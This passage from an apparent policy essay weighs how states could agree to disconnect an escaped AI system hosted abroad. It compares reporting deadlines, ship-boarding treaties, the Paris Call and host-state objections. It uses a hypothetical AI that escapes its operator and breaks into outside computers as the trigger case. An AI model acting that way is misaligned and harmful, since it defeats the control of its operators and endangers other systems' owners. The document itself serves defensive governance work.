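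It also compares reporting deadlines elsewhere. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. None of these rules requires anyone to inform a foreign government. If H learned of an escaped system only through such a report, A might know about it days earlier. A's call would then be more valuable to H but harder to believe.

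*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a regime for the United States that covers more of the response. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. If the system were running in the United States, that agency would be a natural one for A to call. But the proposed regime is domestic, and in the invented case the weights could leave within 24 hours even under the cap.

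Some campaigners for a halt to superintelligence have drafted treaties under which states could act against prohibited AI facilities, by sabotage or force if milder measures fail. A member could consent to such action on its territory by signing, if the text makes clear which methods it covers. If the treaty only gave a general permission to act "where necessary", A and H would have to argue about notice during the emergency. A treaty can't give consent for a country that hasn't joined it, and someone who wanted to run a prohibited facility would probably build it in such a country.

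The newest text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the first to sign. The version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries. Neither list includes the United States or China, but both include Bahrain, which lost cloud services earlier in the year when Iran attacked targets on its territory.

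The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of AI control, and in exploring whether they need a mechanism for cooperation. Developers promise to build in ways to shut down model operations "within their control", which may not help with an uncontrolled system. The text sets no deadline for alerts and has no rule on notifying a host state or getting its consent to foreign action. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak.

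The promised alerts could even cause trouble for A. Under the text, alerts would pass between governments, between companies, and between the two. If A reported the system in H through a channel read by companies, including the system's operator, A would be warning the operator directly. The signatories could avoid this by creating a separate channel for governments and barring anyone from forwarding an alert until the host has isolated the machines.

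### Objections from host states

No government appears to have offered another a treaty right to switch off AI infrastructure on its territory, so there is no record of how hosts would respond, but the arguments over ship boarding give a fair idea. North Korea called the seizure of the *So San* piracy. China said that countries should deal with weapons proliferation by political and diplomatic means within international law. In 2004 Indonesia and Malaysia rejected an American proposal for US special forces to police the Malacca Strait, off their own coasts. Liberia had just signed a boarding agreement, but it covered ships that might be thousands of kilometres away. A data centre agreement would be more like the Malacca proposal, because the foreign action would take place on the host's own territory.

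A host might fear that A alone would decide what counts as dangerous. Ahlström points out that the members of the Proliferation Security Initiative never jointly defined which countries were "of proliferation concern", and left the decision to whoever took part in an interception. They were also vague about "related materials", many of which have peaceful uses. A host could worry that A would begin with escaped AI systems and later use the same right against a company that broke American export controls.

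The natural reply is to define the trigger by what the system has done. A and H could agree, for example, that a request is valid only if the system has broken into computers outside the operator's control and the operator has failed to stop it. A could not then make a valid request just because a model was powerful or Chinese. It also could not make one when a system was clearly preparing a break-in but had not yet carried it out, so A would give up some chances to act early in return for H's signature.

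Hosts may also object that the burden is one-sided. The ship-boarding agreements are formally reciprocal, but Liberia is unlikely to stop an American freighter at sea. If A wants a right to disconnect machines in H, it should agree to the same rule for its own data centres. Many American officials would probably find that hard to accept.

H could keep a right to refuse, as the flag states did. If H refused, A would have revealed the target without gaining consent, but a refusal after a proper request would help A show that it had tried the lawful alternative, which the plea of necessity normally requires. The ship agreements also expressly preserve any other rights each side has under international law. With a similar clause, H could answer every request promptly and still suffer an unannounced attack. H could therefore reasonably demand that A always use the agreed procedure first, giving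 up surprise in return for a quick answer.

Other clauses can make a state less wary of signing. Denmark ratified a 2005 treaty on maritime terrorism. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee describes the treaty's boarding rules as based on the flag state's consent. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Denmark's reservation that when it permits a boarding, it agrees only not to complain that its sovereignty was infringed, and does not let another state take legal action on its behalf. H could adopt the same wording to let A's engineers cut a cable without letting them act as H's police.

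H also needs to be able to end the agreement. Belize can end its agreement with a year's notice, while the US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) requires only 90 days. Either period would stop a host from withdrawing on the day of an emergency, and the shorter one might persuade a nervous parliament to try the arrangement. Cyprus also secured a report on each boarding within ten days, and talks about compensation if the suspicion proved unfounded.

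Some hosts will worry about losing business, because a customer may prefer a country where no foreign government can ask for a disconnection. Liberia's experience is mildly encouraging, as its ship register has become the world's largest by tonnage since it signed its boarding agreement. But shipowners may just think boardings are unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) recounts early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure, so its record can't show how hosts or customers would react to frequent use.

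Rivals such as the United States and China are very unlikely to accept silence as consent or to let the other side's engineers into their networks. A promise by each side to isolate its own machines on request seems more realistic, because neither would have to let foreign officials into its buildings. They could start with a test in which each asks the other to disconnect a rack of machines that runs nothing important, and times how long it takes.
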